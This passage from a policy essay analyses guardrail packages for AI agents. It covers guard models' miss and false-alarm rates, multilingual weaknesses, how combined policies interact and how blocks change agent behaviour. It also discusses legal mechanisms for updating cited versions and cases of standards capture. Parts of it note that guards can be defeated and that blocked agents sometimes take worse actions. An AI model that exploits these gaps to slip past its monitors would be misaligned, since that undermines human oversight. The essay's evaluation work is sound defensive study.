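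The reasons a guard logs may sound plausible without showing an inspector what in the text was unsafe. Three of the guard families in the same study give reasons for their verdicts, and Wu and colleagues compared the text each guard cited with the passages that justified the label. No guard reached 15 on a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap.

All these tests measure performance on particular sets of cases. Determined users can defeat current guardrails, and checks on tool calls miss some of the actions agents take.

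### False alarms and the approver's workload

When real violations are rare, even a 9% false alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose the accountant's agent, with its 200 emails a week, leaks a record in one email out of every 10,000, or roughly once a year. If a guard had PolyGuard-8B's error rates on those emails, it would stop about 18 harmless ones each week. Whoever reviewed the alarms would dismiss more than 900 for each true one, and would probably stop reading them carefully within months.

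Guards also tend to raise false alarms about the tools that matter most to a regulator. In *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a guard on individual tool calls, harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of 307 false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) identifies false alarms as the main reason that guarded robots and similar agents completed fewer safe tasks. It also reports that checks on a detailed plan raised more false alarms than checks at an earlier stage, so a guard's accuracy depends partly on when a firm runs it.

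Developers can reduce misses by making a guard stricter, but the guard may then block far more harmless items. Ray used a standard statistical method to set a threshold for each of 23 guard models so that it would miss no more than 5% of violations. Every resulting threshold blocked everything. With a limit of 10%, one of the better models missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items. The test used just 132 short instructions, and the method sets stricter thresholds when the sample is small, so a larger set might give better results. Still, if an authority required very few misses but set no limit on false alarms, a package could comply by blocking everything.

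### Languages other than English

A high overall accuracy score can hide poor performance in other languages. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 classified 81% of prompts correctly on a large multilingual set, and nearly all the prompts it flagged were harmful. Yet it caught only 58% of the harmful prompts in that set, and 29% of those in a second multilingual set.

Researchers often rate guards by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Exstill* (2026), which also tested its makers' own guards, reports that Llama Guard 4 scored 75.8 on English prompts and 56.3 on prompts in five other languages. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B fell only from 89.9 to 88.3, but it flagged more than a fifth of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

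In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, 17 of the 18 guards did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones. But the biggest known losses are in languages with less training data. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on conversations in ten African languages, with policies based on questions by 155 local experts, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3 when the policy and conversation were both in English, 84.9 when the conversation was in an African language, and 78.3 when the policy was in that language too. The larger version dropped from 95.1 to 52.0.

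Machine translation may account for some of the loss, although the researchers discarded poor translations. The loss is still a problem for regulators, who would normally publish a policy in the language of the people they protect. In this test, both versions of the guard were less accurate with a translated policy. Targeted training can help. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 89.1 for English prompts and 87.9 on average for ten Indian languages. A regulator can't infer performance in other languages from an English test, so it should ask for results in each language that the firm's clients use.

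### Several policies at once

A firm with many duties will run many policies, and policies that work well separately can together stop useful work. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives a formula for combining them. Each policy scores a proposed action from 0 to 1 for the probability that it breaks that policy. If the scores are p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>n</sub>, the probability that the action breaks at least one policy is

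> v = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

The product is the chance that the action breaks none of the policies. Suppose the recruitment agent is about to email an applicant, and the email scores 3% on each of ten policies. The chance that it breaks none is 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 74%, so the combined score is about 26%. If the firm pauses every action that scores above 20%, it will pause this email, even though each individual score is only 3%. With 100 policies at 1% each, the combined score is 63%.

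The formula gives 26%, but it is correct only if the policies are independent, and they often won't be. If all ten are reacting to the same unfamiliar address, for example, the true chance of a violation could be as low as 3%. If no two of the policies could be broken together, it would be 30%.

The scores may not be probabilities. The example engine in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats them as indicators of severity, because nobody yet has enough labelled records to check whether actions scored at 3% are violations 3% of the time. The paper recommends running new policies on realistic tasks in a mode that only records their verdicts before letting them block anything.

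False alarms also build up over the steps of a task. A guard that wrongly blocks 5% of calls, independently each time, will interrupt 54% of 15-call tasks (1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>). This is one reason Shang and colleagues' guard blocked so many harmless runs in the multi-agent records, which averaged about 15 calls each. A package maker could truthfully advertise a 5% false-alarm rate, but the firm's staff would see more than half of such tasks interrupted and might switch the package off.

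### What happens after a block

When a guard blocks a call, the agent usually tries something else, which can be helpful. Hong and colleagues suggest that their coded checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks partly because a clear refusal prompts the agent to find a permitted way to do the job.

A guard can also cause failures. Ray ran a small agent through 949 episodes in which outsiders tried to misdirect it, once without a guard and once with a guard that checked its calls. The attacks succeeded 45 times without the guard (4.7%) and 4 times with it (0.4%). But the guard blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guard and 5 succeeded only with it. In those five, being blocked had apparently led the agent to take worse actions. A second guard blocked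 far fewer calls, and its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

A firm therefore can't treat the number of blocked calls in its log as the number of harms prevented. Some of those calls were harmless, some harmful ones may have succeeded on a later attempt, and in a few cases the block made things worse. The firm can measure the overall effect only by comparing complete tasks run with and without the guard.

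In the recruitment example, blocking an action may not prevent any harm. Suppose the agent wrongly ranks a qualified applicant last. The package holds the rejection email for approval, and the recruiter notices that something is off and refuses to send it. The log now shows a blocked action and a working approval step, but the applicant is still last on the list, and the company interviews the people at the top. The harm came from the ranking, which the agent completed before it proposed any email. To prevent it, the recruiter would have had to understand why the applicant came last and correct the ranking, which is much closer to what Article 14 requires.

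### A test before a package counts as evidence

An authority should accept a package as evidence that a duty is met only if the firm's own installation has passed a test for that duty. A vendor's score is not enough, because accuracy varies with the task, the language, the settings and the other policies in force. The firm would test the version it runs, connected to its own agent, with its own lists and thresholds and every other policy switched on.

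Someone other than the maintainer should write the test cases, working from the legal duty and without looking at the package's rules. The maintainer shouldn't see the cases beforehand. A tester who started from the email rule's code would try the one domain it blocks and pass the rule, but one who started from the duty to protect client records would soon try a different domain.

Before the test, the authority would set limits on misses and false alarms for each language in use. As with rare leaks, a guard would have to catch all of about 300 violations to give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. None of the guards in the table above would come close to that, though coded checks on amounts or approvals might well pass. The firm would also run complete tasks with and without the package and count the leaks or wrong decisions that remained and the work left undone. Ray proposes a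 similar minimum for published results. They would report both error rates at the setting in use, describe the cases on which that setting is based, and include reruns that can show whether blocking changes the agent's behaviour.

A test of human oversight has to include the people who do the overseeing. The authority could plant mistakes among the recruitment agent's recommendations, such as a qualified applicant ranked last, and see how many the recruiters catch and correct at their normal pace of work. It would stop the planted cases before they affected a real applicant. If the recruiters approve most of the mistakes, the oversight has failed, even if a complete log of approvals shows that the approval step ran.

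## Which version is the law and how updates take effect

A firm passes such a test with one version of the package. By the time an authority writes that version into a regulation, the maintainer may have published a dozen newer ones. The regulation therefore has to specify which version counts and what happens when the next one comes out.

### Why US agencies must cite a fixed edition

US federal agencies have little choice over which version applies, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.51.1 Policy*, incorporation by reference covers only the approved edition of a document, not "future amendments or revisions".

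Bremer defends the ban on dynamic references. People can tell from a dated reference what the law required on a given day, without having to find out which edition was the publisher's latest at the time. Federal law also generally requires an agency to propose a rule change and consider the public's comments before making it, and an automatic update would skip both steps. Bremer puts most weight on the agency's judgment, because an agency that approved of one edition has no reason to assume it will approve of the next. Congress also gave the power to regulate to the agency, so passing it to a private publisher may breach the constitutional limits on delegation, a problem that a fixed reference avoids because the agency has read what it adopts.

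The point about notice is weaker for an open-source package, because a public repository records the date of every change. The other reasons are at least as strong for packages as for paper standards, because a maintainer can change a rule much faster than a standards committee.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) acknowledged in 2009 that it cannot legally update its rules by referring to the "current" or "most recent" edition of a standard. In 2011 it explained that doing so would delegate the government's authority to standards bodies and deprive the public of the comment period. OSHA also complained that the standards it cites go out of date quickly and that employers then struggle to obtain them. In 2012 its rules still cited crane standards from the 1960s. Bremer points out that a construction company with a modern crane may be safer than the rule requires and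 still technically violate it.

Some agencies have enforced newer editions of documents without updating the rules that cite them. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (1979) reported numerous references to documents that had since changed, "even though the agency enforces the later edition". Anyone who looked up the cited edition would have read a different version from the one being enforced. The office responded by withdrawing every existing approval, in stages from July 1980 to April 1981, and making agencies apply again for each document they still wanted to use. With software, an agency could enforce a newer version by accident. An inspector whose testing tool installs the newest release of a package would be judging firms against a version that had not been adopted as law.

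Agencies also have lawful ways to work around an outdated reference. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer standard if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as effective as the rule requires. OSHA can treat use of a newer edition as a "de minimis" violation, meaning it has no direct bearing on safety, though the employer still gets a citation. For uncontroversial updates, an agency can save months by publishing a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless anyone files an adverse comment.

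### State, EU and drug law

The federal regulation doesn't bind the states, and some state laws refer to the latest edition of a private text. Courts disagree about whether this is allowed. Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law required doctors to rate injuries under "the most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association. In *Protz* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck the provision down because it delegated lawmaking to a private body. The court observed that the association could revise the guide every ten years or every ten weeks, and that each revision would become law on publication. The legislature restored the scheme in 2018 by naming one edition. New Mexico's Supreme Court had upheld a similar reference to the same guide in 1996.

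EU practice is closer to the federal rule. The European Commission lists a particular edition of a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, and a revised edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it too. The Commission often lets the old edition stay in effect for a transition period, during which a manufacturer may use either. A regulator of guardrail packages would probably want the same overlap, so a firm could test an update on its own agents before it had to switch.

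Congress can pass a statute that adopts a private standard along with its future revisions, which an agency can't do by regulation. Since 1906 federal drug law has relied on the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a collection of drug standards that a private nonprofit revises. A medicine sold under a name listed there is legally adulterated if it falls short of the listed strength, quality or purity, and the publisher's revisions apply without a new rule from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Critics have long called this an unlawful delegation, but that part of the law has survived for over a century. Courts have been more cautious about letting the publisher decide which products the law covers. In 1975 a federal court in New Jersey refused to treat a home pregnancy test as a drug merely because the pharmacopeia listed its chemical ingredients.

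Drug law also allows some departures from the private text. A seller may generally deviate from the listed strength, quality or purity if the label states the difference, and the FDA can set its own test if the publisher's is inadequate and the publisher fails to fix it. A compulsory recipient check would need a similar allowance, such as a right to use a different check and explain why.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates figures that help to set the charge on carriers. The Court allowed the company's role because the government's communications regulator keeps the final say, even though the figures stand if the regulator takes no action within 14 days. The decision is encouraging for a system in which a maintainer proposes updates and an agency can reject them, although calculating a charge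 involves less discretion than writing a safety rule.

### Ninety days to object to a children's standard

Congress created such a system for toys in 2008 and extended it in 2011 to cribs, high chairs and other products for infants and toddlers. When ASTM revises one of its standards for infant products, it has to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Under the U.S. Code, the revision becomes mandatory 180 days after that notice, or later if the CPSC sets a later date. The CPSC can prevent this by telling ASTM within 90 days that the revision "does not improve the safety" of the product. The same periods and test apply to toys.

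The statute doesn't require the CPSC to consult the public during those 90 days, but the agency does so in practice. ASTM gave notice of a new standard for child safety gates on 20 January 2026, and the CPSC asked for comments a week later. The standard bans built-in pet doors, which small children can escape through or get their heads stuck in. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Gates and Enclosures* (2026) reports that nobody commented and makes the ban mandatory from 19 July 2026, 180 days after the notice. A similar request about playpens in 2024 drew one anonymous comment, according to the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Play Yards* (2025).

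The CPSC has voted to reject an entire revision at least four times, unanimously each time. CPSC's *ASTM's Revisions to Safety Standards for Durable Infant or Toddler Products* (2012) records the first vote, on toddler beds. In September 2022 the CPSC rejected a revision that would have allowed bassinets without legs, which parents can put on beds and countertops, as Hoehn-Saric, Trumka and Boyle explain in *Joint Statement* (2022). It rejected a revision on children's folding chairs that November, and one in February 2023 that would have allowed thicker mattresses in playpens. Rejection is still the exception, as the CPSC accepted three of the four playpen revisions published between 2013 and 2024 and all three gate revisions that ASTM notified it of.

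When the CPSC rejects a revision, it can lose good changes along with bad ones. The folding-chair revision contained a new test to stop children's heads getting trapped, as well as a change that reduced safety. Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric voted against the whole revision and urged ASTM to send back the new test by itself (*Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric*, 2022). The rejected playpen revision also had a wider limit on loops of cord, which can strangle a child. That limit became mandatory for playpens only in April 2025, after ASTM included it in another edition.

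The toy provision is more flexible, since it lets the CPSC adopt "a section of the revision". *Proposed Revision of ASTM F963 Mandatory Toy Standard* (Pollitzer and DiMatteo, 2017) recommended using this power for the 2017 edition. ASTM had added a sentence to a test method without a committee vote and without showing it to the CPSC's staff. The sentence exempted push and pull toys from the limit on continuous noise, leaving only a limit designed for sudden sounds such as gunshots. The CPSC adopted the edition without that sentence. It has also accepted updates while keeping its own additions to a standard, as it did for crib mattresses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Revised Mandatory Safety Requirements for Crib Mattresses*.

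Clerical mistakes can become law in the same way. In 2015 ASTM published a toddler-bed standard with new requirements for side rails but accidentally left out the tests for them. ASTM began correcting it but did not withdraw its notice, so the 180-day period kept running. Eighteen days before the deadline for objecting, Pollitzer (2015), in *ASTM's Revisions to Toddler Bed Standard*, gave the commissioners the staff's advice to reject the standard. The 2016 toy standard also omitted some wording by mistake, and the CPSC had to relax enforcement of testing for certain toys that fire projectiles until ASTM corrected the text.

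The legal test causes problems when a revision does not affect safety. CPSC staff advised accepting standards for bath seats and cribs that were "essentially identical" to the existing rules (CPSC, 2012). In CPSC's *Proposed Revision to 16 C.F.R. § 1231, Safety Standard for High Chairs* (2022), a commissioner argued instead that the agency must reject a "safety-neutral" revision because it does not improve safety. The commissioner's reading is closer to the statute's wording, but it would be a poor rule for software, because many releases tidy up code or improve speed without changing any verdict.

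The procedure also depends on ASTM notifying the CPSC. ASTM published a standard for gates in 2023 but never notified the CPSC, so that edition did not automatically become mandatory. A similar notice requirement could be useful for a package that changes often, because the maintainer could publish at any time and submit only some releases for legal effect. However, the maintainer would then also control which improvements the authority could consider.

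Congress has chosen different periods and tests for other products. For garage-door openers, the U.S. Code gives the CPSC only 30 days to object to a revision of the safety rules. To object, the CPSC must find that the revision does not carry out the law's purpose of protecting people from being trapped under the door. A revised limit on sulphur in drywall follows the 180-day timetable, but the test is whether the new limit would still prevent unusual corrosion in homes. For portable fuel containers, the CPSC asks the public in its *Notice of Availability of Updated ASTM Standard* (2023) whether a revision still meets the law's requirements on flames entering the container. For swimming-pool drain covers, the default is reversed, and a revision takes effect only if the CPSC finds it in the public interest and gives 30 days' notice. Tests tied to a specific hazard would suit guardrail packages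 better than a general test of improvement. For example, an authority could ask whether a new version still stops agents from sending client records to unapproved recipients.

### A package with monthly releases

Suppose a maintainer releases a new version of a recipient check every 30 days. An authority picks the current version and makes it binding through a rulemaking that takes 18 months. When the rule takes effect, the law is 18 versions behind. If the authority immediately starts another 18-month rulemaking, the gap will grow to 35 versions before the new rule replaces the old one.

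Under the CPSC's timetable, the law would always be six versions behind if the agency were notified of each release on the day it came out. If each release instead took effect after a 30-day objection period, as with garage-door openers, the law would be one version behind. With a dynamic reference, the law would always match the latest release.

| How updates take effect | Versions behind | Review by the authority | Public comment |
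|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month rulemakings, one after another | 18 to 35 | Full review of one version in 18 | Formal comments, which the authority must consider |
| 180 days after notice | 6 | 90 days for each version | Not guaranteed, though the CPSC asks for it |
| After a 30-day objection period | 1 | 30 days for each version | Not guaranteed |
| Dynamic reference | 0 | None before the version binds firms | Whatever the maintainer offers |

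The rulemaking gives the public its best opportunity to comment, but on a version that is long out of date by the time the rule takes effect. It also combines changes from 18 releases into one proposal, so a bad change is easier to miss. The 180-day procedure spreads the work out, but for a single package the authority would have three versions under review at any time and twelve decisions to make each year. ASTM, by comparison, revised its toy standard in 2008, 2011, 2016, 2017 and 2023. Monthly requests for comments on a software update may well draw no replies if a request about playpens draws only one.

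Firms and testers also need time to adapt. When the CPSC was considering the 2017 toy standard, it had accepted more than 100 laboratories to test to the 2016 edition, but more than 100 others were still approved only for the 2011 edition. Auditors of AI agents could hardly renew their accreditation every month, so the authority would probably have to accredit them for the method of testing a package and let them apply it to each new version.

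The delay matters most when a release fixes a real gap. If the maintainer corrected the email rule in January, the 180-day procedure would make the correction compulsory in July. A careful firm would want to install it immediately, but if the law recognised only the old version, doing so would put the firm in breach until July. An update procedure therefore needs one date from which firms may use a new version and a later date from which they must.

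### What a version number leaves out

The edition of a paper standard usually identifies its text completely. Software is different, partly because a tiny edit can change many verdicts. The email rule blocks addresses that end in "@example.net". If a developer deleted the "@", the rule would also block mail.example.net, which may be sensible, and notexample.net, which belongs to somebody else. Changing one digit of a classifier's cut-off score can matter even more. One sentence in the toy standard had a similar effect on noisy toys, but an official reading a summary of changes will find it harder to guess which edits matter in a software package.

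A vendor can retrain a hosted guard model on its own servers without giving it a new version number. As far as the firm could tell, it would still be running the cited version, but the service might allow an email on Tuesday that it had blocked on Monday. Neither the firm nor the authority could later rerun Monday's model to find out why. Citing a fixed version would therefore do little to keep the package's behavior the same unless the authority also required the vendor to give each model its own identifier, keep the model unchanged, and make it available for as long as the reference remains in force.

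Dependencies are a further complication, as they are for paper standards. Bremer describes an OSHA proposal to incorporate a fire-safety standard on combustible dust that required compliance with 36 other standards, which in turn cited more. When a standard cites another without giving a date, it can be unclear which edition applies, or whether the second standard is binding at all. The Office of the Federal Register doesn't check this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission settled the matter for one engineering standard by declaring that the standards cited in it were not legal requirements. Bremer recommends that every agency state its position on cited standards and separately incorporate any it wants to be binding.

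The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's answer wouldn't work for most software, because a package can't run without its dependencies. If the email rule's policy engine changed how it compares capital letters, the Rego file would stay the same but Partner@EXAMPLE.NET might get a different verdict. Developers already handle this with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency, usually with a digital fingerprint of its contents. An authority that wanted a fully static reference would cite the lock file together with the package, any parent manifests and the settings. Like a version pin, a lock file also keeps out fixes, so the authority would need a separate, faster procedure for withdrawing a dangerous version in an emergency.

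### Designs for routine updates

The simplest way to avoid holding firms back is to cite a minimum version. A rule might require "version 2.3 or later", so that a firm could install 2.4 on the day it came out. But if version 2.6 dropped the check on copied recipients, a firm that upgraded would be less careful than one that stayed on 2.3, and both would comply. The wording would also give legal effect to texts the authority had never seen, which a US agency can't do through incorporation by reference. The Coast Guard's approach avoids both problems. The law would name version 2.3, and a newer version would count if somebody showed that it was at least as protective. The maintainer of a shared package could provide that evidence once for all its users.

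An authority could also separate the rules from the data used to detect violations. The rule that agents may not send client records to unapproved recipients should change rarely and only after public comment. A list of patterns that identify new kinds of tracking token may need to change every day, and no agency could hold a comment period on each update. The payment-card industry's security standard already treats antivirus software this way, requiring firms to keep their anti-malware tools current without naming a version of the virus definitions.

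The division between rule and data isn't clean, because some data decide what the rule means. Both of the following edits add a line to a data file, but a new tracking pattern helps software recognise something the rule already forbids, while a new domain on the list of outsiders changes what is forbidden. US sanctions law has the same issue, since the ban on dealing with listed people stays the same while the list changes often, but there the government publishes the list itself. For email agents, the list of approved recipients should come from the firm and its clients, and the maintainer shouldn't be able to edit it through an update. A guard model can't be divided this way at all, because the same weights both define the category and detect its members.

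A more promising idea is to publish how each release changes verdicts on a fixed set of test cases. Bremer notes that the CPSC's statutes require the standards body to announce a revision but not to explain the changes, which leaves that work to the agency. Some other agencies get better results by asking whoever wants an update to identify and justify the changes. With software, the maintainer can automate much of this by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 proposed emails and publishing every case in which the verdict differed. If 31 emails went from "allow" to "deny" and 9 from "deny" to "allow", an official could read all 40 in an hour, starting with the 9 that the new version no longer blocks. If toys could have been tested this way, the results would have shown that the sentence about push and pull toys allowed noisy toys to pass that had previously failed.

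Such a comparison covers only what is in the test set. Even if no verdict changes in 10,000 cases drawn at random from real traffic, the new version could still change up to about 0.03% of verdicts on that traffic, at 95% confidence. For the accountant's agent, with its 200 emails a week, that is up to about three emails a year. Attackers will also look for cases that nobody thought to include, and a maintainer may start writing rules to suit a test set it knows well. The authority would therefore need a private test set alongside the public one, and would have to add new cases to both. It should keep the old cases so that successive versions remain comparable. For guard models, each case would again have to be run several times.

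These comparisons could make an objection period manageable, since the authority could match its scrutiny to what had changed. A release that altered no verdicts on either set could become an acceptable alternative after a week. One that only blocked more emails might wait 30 days, so that firms could check whether it stopped legitimate work. A release that allowed anything the previous version had blocked would need the authority's express approval, because a protection shouldn't be weakened just because the authority didn't object. The authority should also be able to reject one change and accept the rest. That is easier with code than it was with the folding-chair standard, since a maintainer can often remove a single edit and republish the release within a day, though it would have to rerun the comparison.

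The maintainer could submit one version each quarter to become compulsory, so firms wouldn't have to install every acceptable release. There would be 30 days for objections and another 30 for firms to switch. With monthly releases, the compulsory version would then be two to four versions behind, and the authority would review four candidates a year instead of twelve. In the US, however, an agency can't make future versions binding in advance unless Congress authorises it, as it did for toys. Without such a statute, the agency could require firms to achieve the outcome and cite a fixed version as one accepted way to do so. It could accept newer versions on proof of equivalence, and update the citation by direct final rule when nobody objected. A firm that installed a correction as soon as it was released would then have a lawful way to show compliance.

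## Who decides what goes into a package

An authority that reviews each new version sees only the changes the package's maintainer decided to make. If a patients' association asked for a stricter recipient check and the maintainer refused, no verdict would change and the authority would have nothing to review. Whoever can accept or refuse changes therefore has a lot of influence over a cited rule, even if officials approve every release.

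### How to recognise capture

Capture means steering rules towards the interests of the firms they bind. People often allege it because of who attended a meeting, so it helps to have a definition that evidence could contradict. Capture has happened if a rule serves those firms better than one from a balanced process would have, and if the firms' own efforts caused this. A balanced process gives a real say to everyone the rule affects, including the people it protects. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, requires similar proof: a stated view of the public interest, a shift away from it, and deliberate action by the industry.

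Suppose someone proposes that the email rule allow only listed domains, and Microsoft declines because the change would break its customers' agents. The decision suits those customers, but it would be capture only if a group that knew the same costs and also included accountants' clients would have accepted the change. That group might well refuse too, if the stricter rule blocked too much of the clients' own mail.

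Ordinary reliance on experts can look much the same from outside. Microsoft's engineers chose the eight points at which ACS can run a check, which few people outside the industry could have done. But a client would have had no reason to choose different points, so the engineers' influence didn't harm the client.

### A letter about the boiler code

Two American antitrust cases show how companies have used a private code against a competitor. *Hydrolevel* concerned ASME's boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. Because a boiler that runs dry can explode, the code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge.

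McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s, Hydrolevel began selling a version with a short time delay, so that surging and bubbling water wouldn't shut off the boiler needlessly. In early 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer, switched to Hydrolevel.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered a letter he had helped to write. He treated his answer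 as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

Hardin wrote that a time delay would leave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. An appeals court later pointed out that a device with a delay can still cut off the fuel in time if it is mounted high enough.

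Hydrolevel complained in 1972. The full committee replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning paragraph that James had suggested. Customers remained reluctant to buy Hydrolevel's product. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the original letter, which became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

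Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold off everything for salvage value except the lawsuit. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME fought the case and lost. The trial court ordered it to pay more than $7 million, but the appeals court found that excessive and sent the amount back for recalculation.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Five of the six justices in the majority held that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations by people who appear to have its authority, even if they act only for their own employers. They reasoned that only ASME could put safeguards in place, and that excusing it for violations it didn't know about would encourage it not to look for them. Justice Powell, in dissent, feared that ASME would stop answering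 questions. It received 20,000 to 30,000 a year about the boiler code alone.

ASME kept answering questions and began publishing its interpretations, and it corrected some of them after review. The NFPA now requires the whole responsible committee to vote on any formal interpretation, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor.

*Hydrolevel* fits the definition of capture unusually well, because a larger group answered the same question differently a year later. There is also written evidence of intent, since a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on in 1973, citing his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies".

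Nobody had to change the code. A maintainer of a guardrail package could do something similar by answering a question in the project's public forum, such as whether a competitor's policy engine counts as running the email rule. Once a regulator had cited the package, customers might treat the answer as if it were law.

### A packed vote on the electrical code

The NFPA revises its National Electrical Code every three years. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, but not plastic conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

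Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies to defeat the proposal. They recruited 230 new members and spent more than $100,000 getting them to the meeting. Allied recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. The NFPA's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them.

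A jury found Allied liable and assessed Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The trial judge set the verdict aside because he considered the NFPA similar to a legislature, and antitrust law generally protects people who lobby legislatures. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 7 to 2. It noted that no government had given the NFPA official authority and that many of its decision-makers had money at stake. It also held that following the NFPA's rules was not enough to protect Allied, because a standards body needs safeguards that stop members with such interests from biasing the result.

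The evidence about the code's content is less clear than in *Hydrolevel*. The fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes during a fire in a tall building had some scientific basis, and the jury accepted that Allied acted partly because it believed the conduit was unsafe. The NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. A balanced meeting in 1980 would probably have allowed it at least in low buildings. The NFPA now lets people vote at these meetings only if they have been members for at least 180 days.

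The damages covered only the sales that Indian Head lost through the code's own influence on the market, not those it lost because governments adopted the code. A competitor harmed mainly because a regulator cited a package might therefore find it harder to recover its losses than Indian Head did.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the EU AI Act, doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count them for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It mainly searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom colleagues had named in posts. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil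 society.

The European Commission told the group that more than 200 experts took part. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the share from corporations and consultancies could be as low as 39%, if everyone missing from the count worked outside industry, or as high as 68%, if they all worked for corporations or consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think the sample is biased, but companies have a commercial reason to advertise their work on standards, so LinkedIn data may well overstate their share.

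The committee's inclusiveness group ran its own questionnaire in 2025, and the European Commission reported the results to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, though the Commission gave no response rate. This seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's earlier count. But corporations alone account for only 38% of that sample, so the two results may be compatible, depending largely on whether the questionnaire treated consultants as independents. The Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

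Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because the committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about one another.

Membership is also only a rough guide to influence, because national standards bodies vote on draft standards. A multinational company can join the national body of each country where it has a branch. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation leaders have to present the position their national committee has agreed. One expert recalled realising that people from seven countries who were making similar points "all have the same line manager".

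The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting. They can't vote, but they have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, which reviews ETUC's public newsletter about the committee's work, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But ETUC receives an average of only €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on all standards. An expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the committee's documents. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, but by then the main choices are usually hard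 to reverse.

Research on AI policy in general suggests that early choices matter a lot. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US policy about how the AI industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts gave informed opinions about how influence works, but did not trace particular rules to particular companies.

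Membership figures can't show how much companies influence what a standard requires, because a committee full of company engineers might write a strict standard, and one with few of them might adopt a company's draft unchanged. A dispute about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is better evidence because it concerns what a text requires. According to an expert involved, large US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard under the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

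In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, but the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO's definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profits. The Commission therefore judged the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

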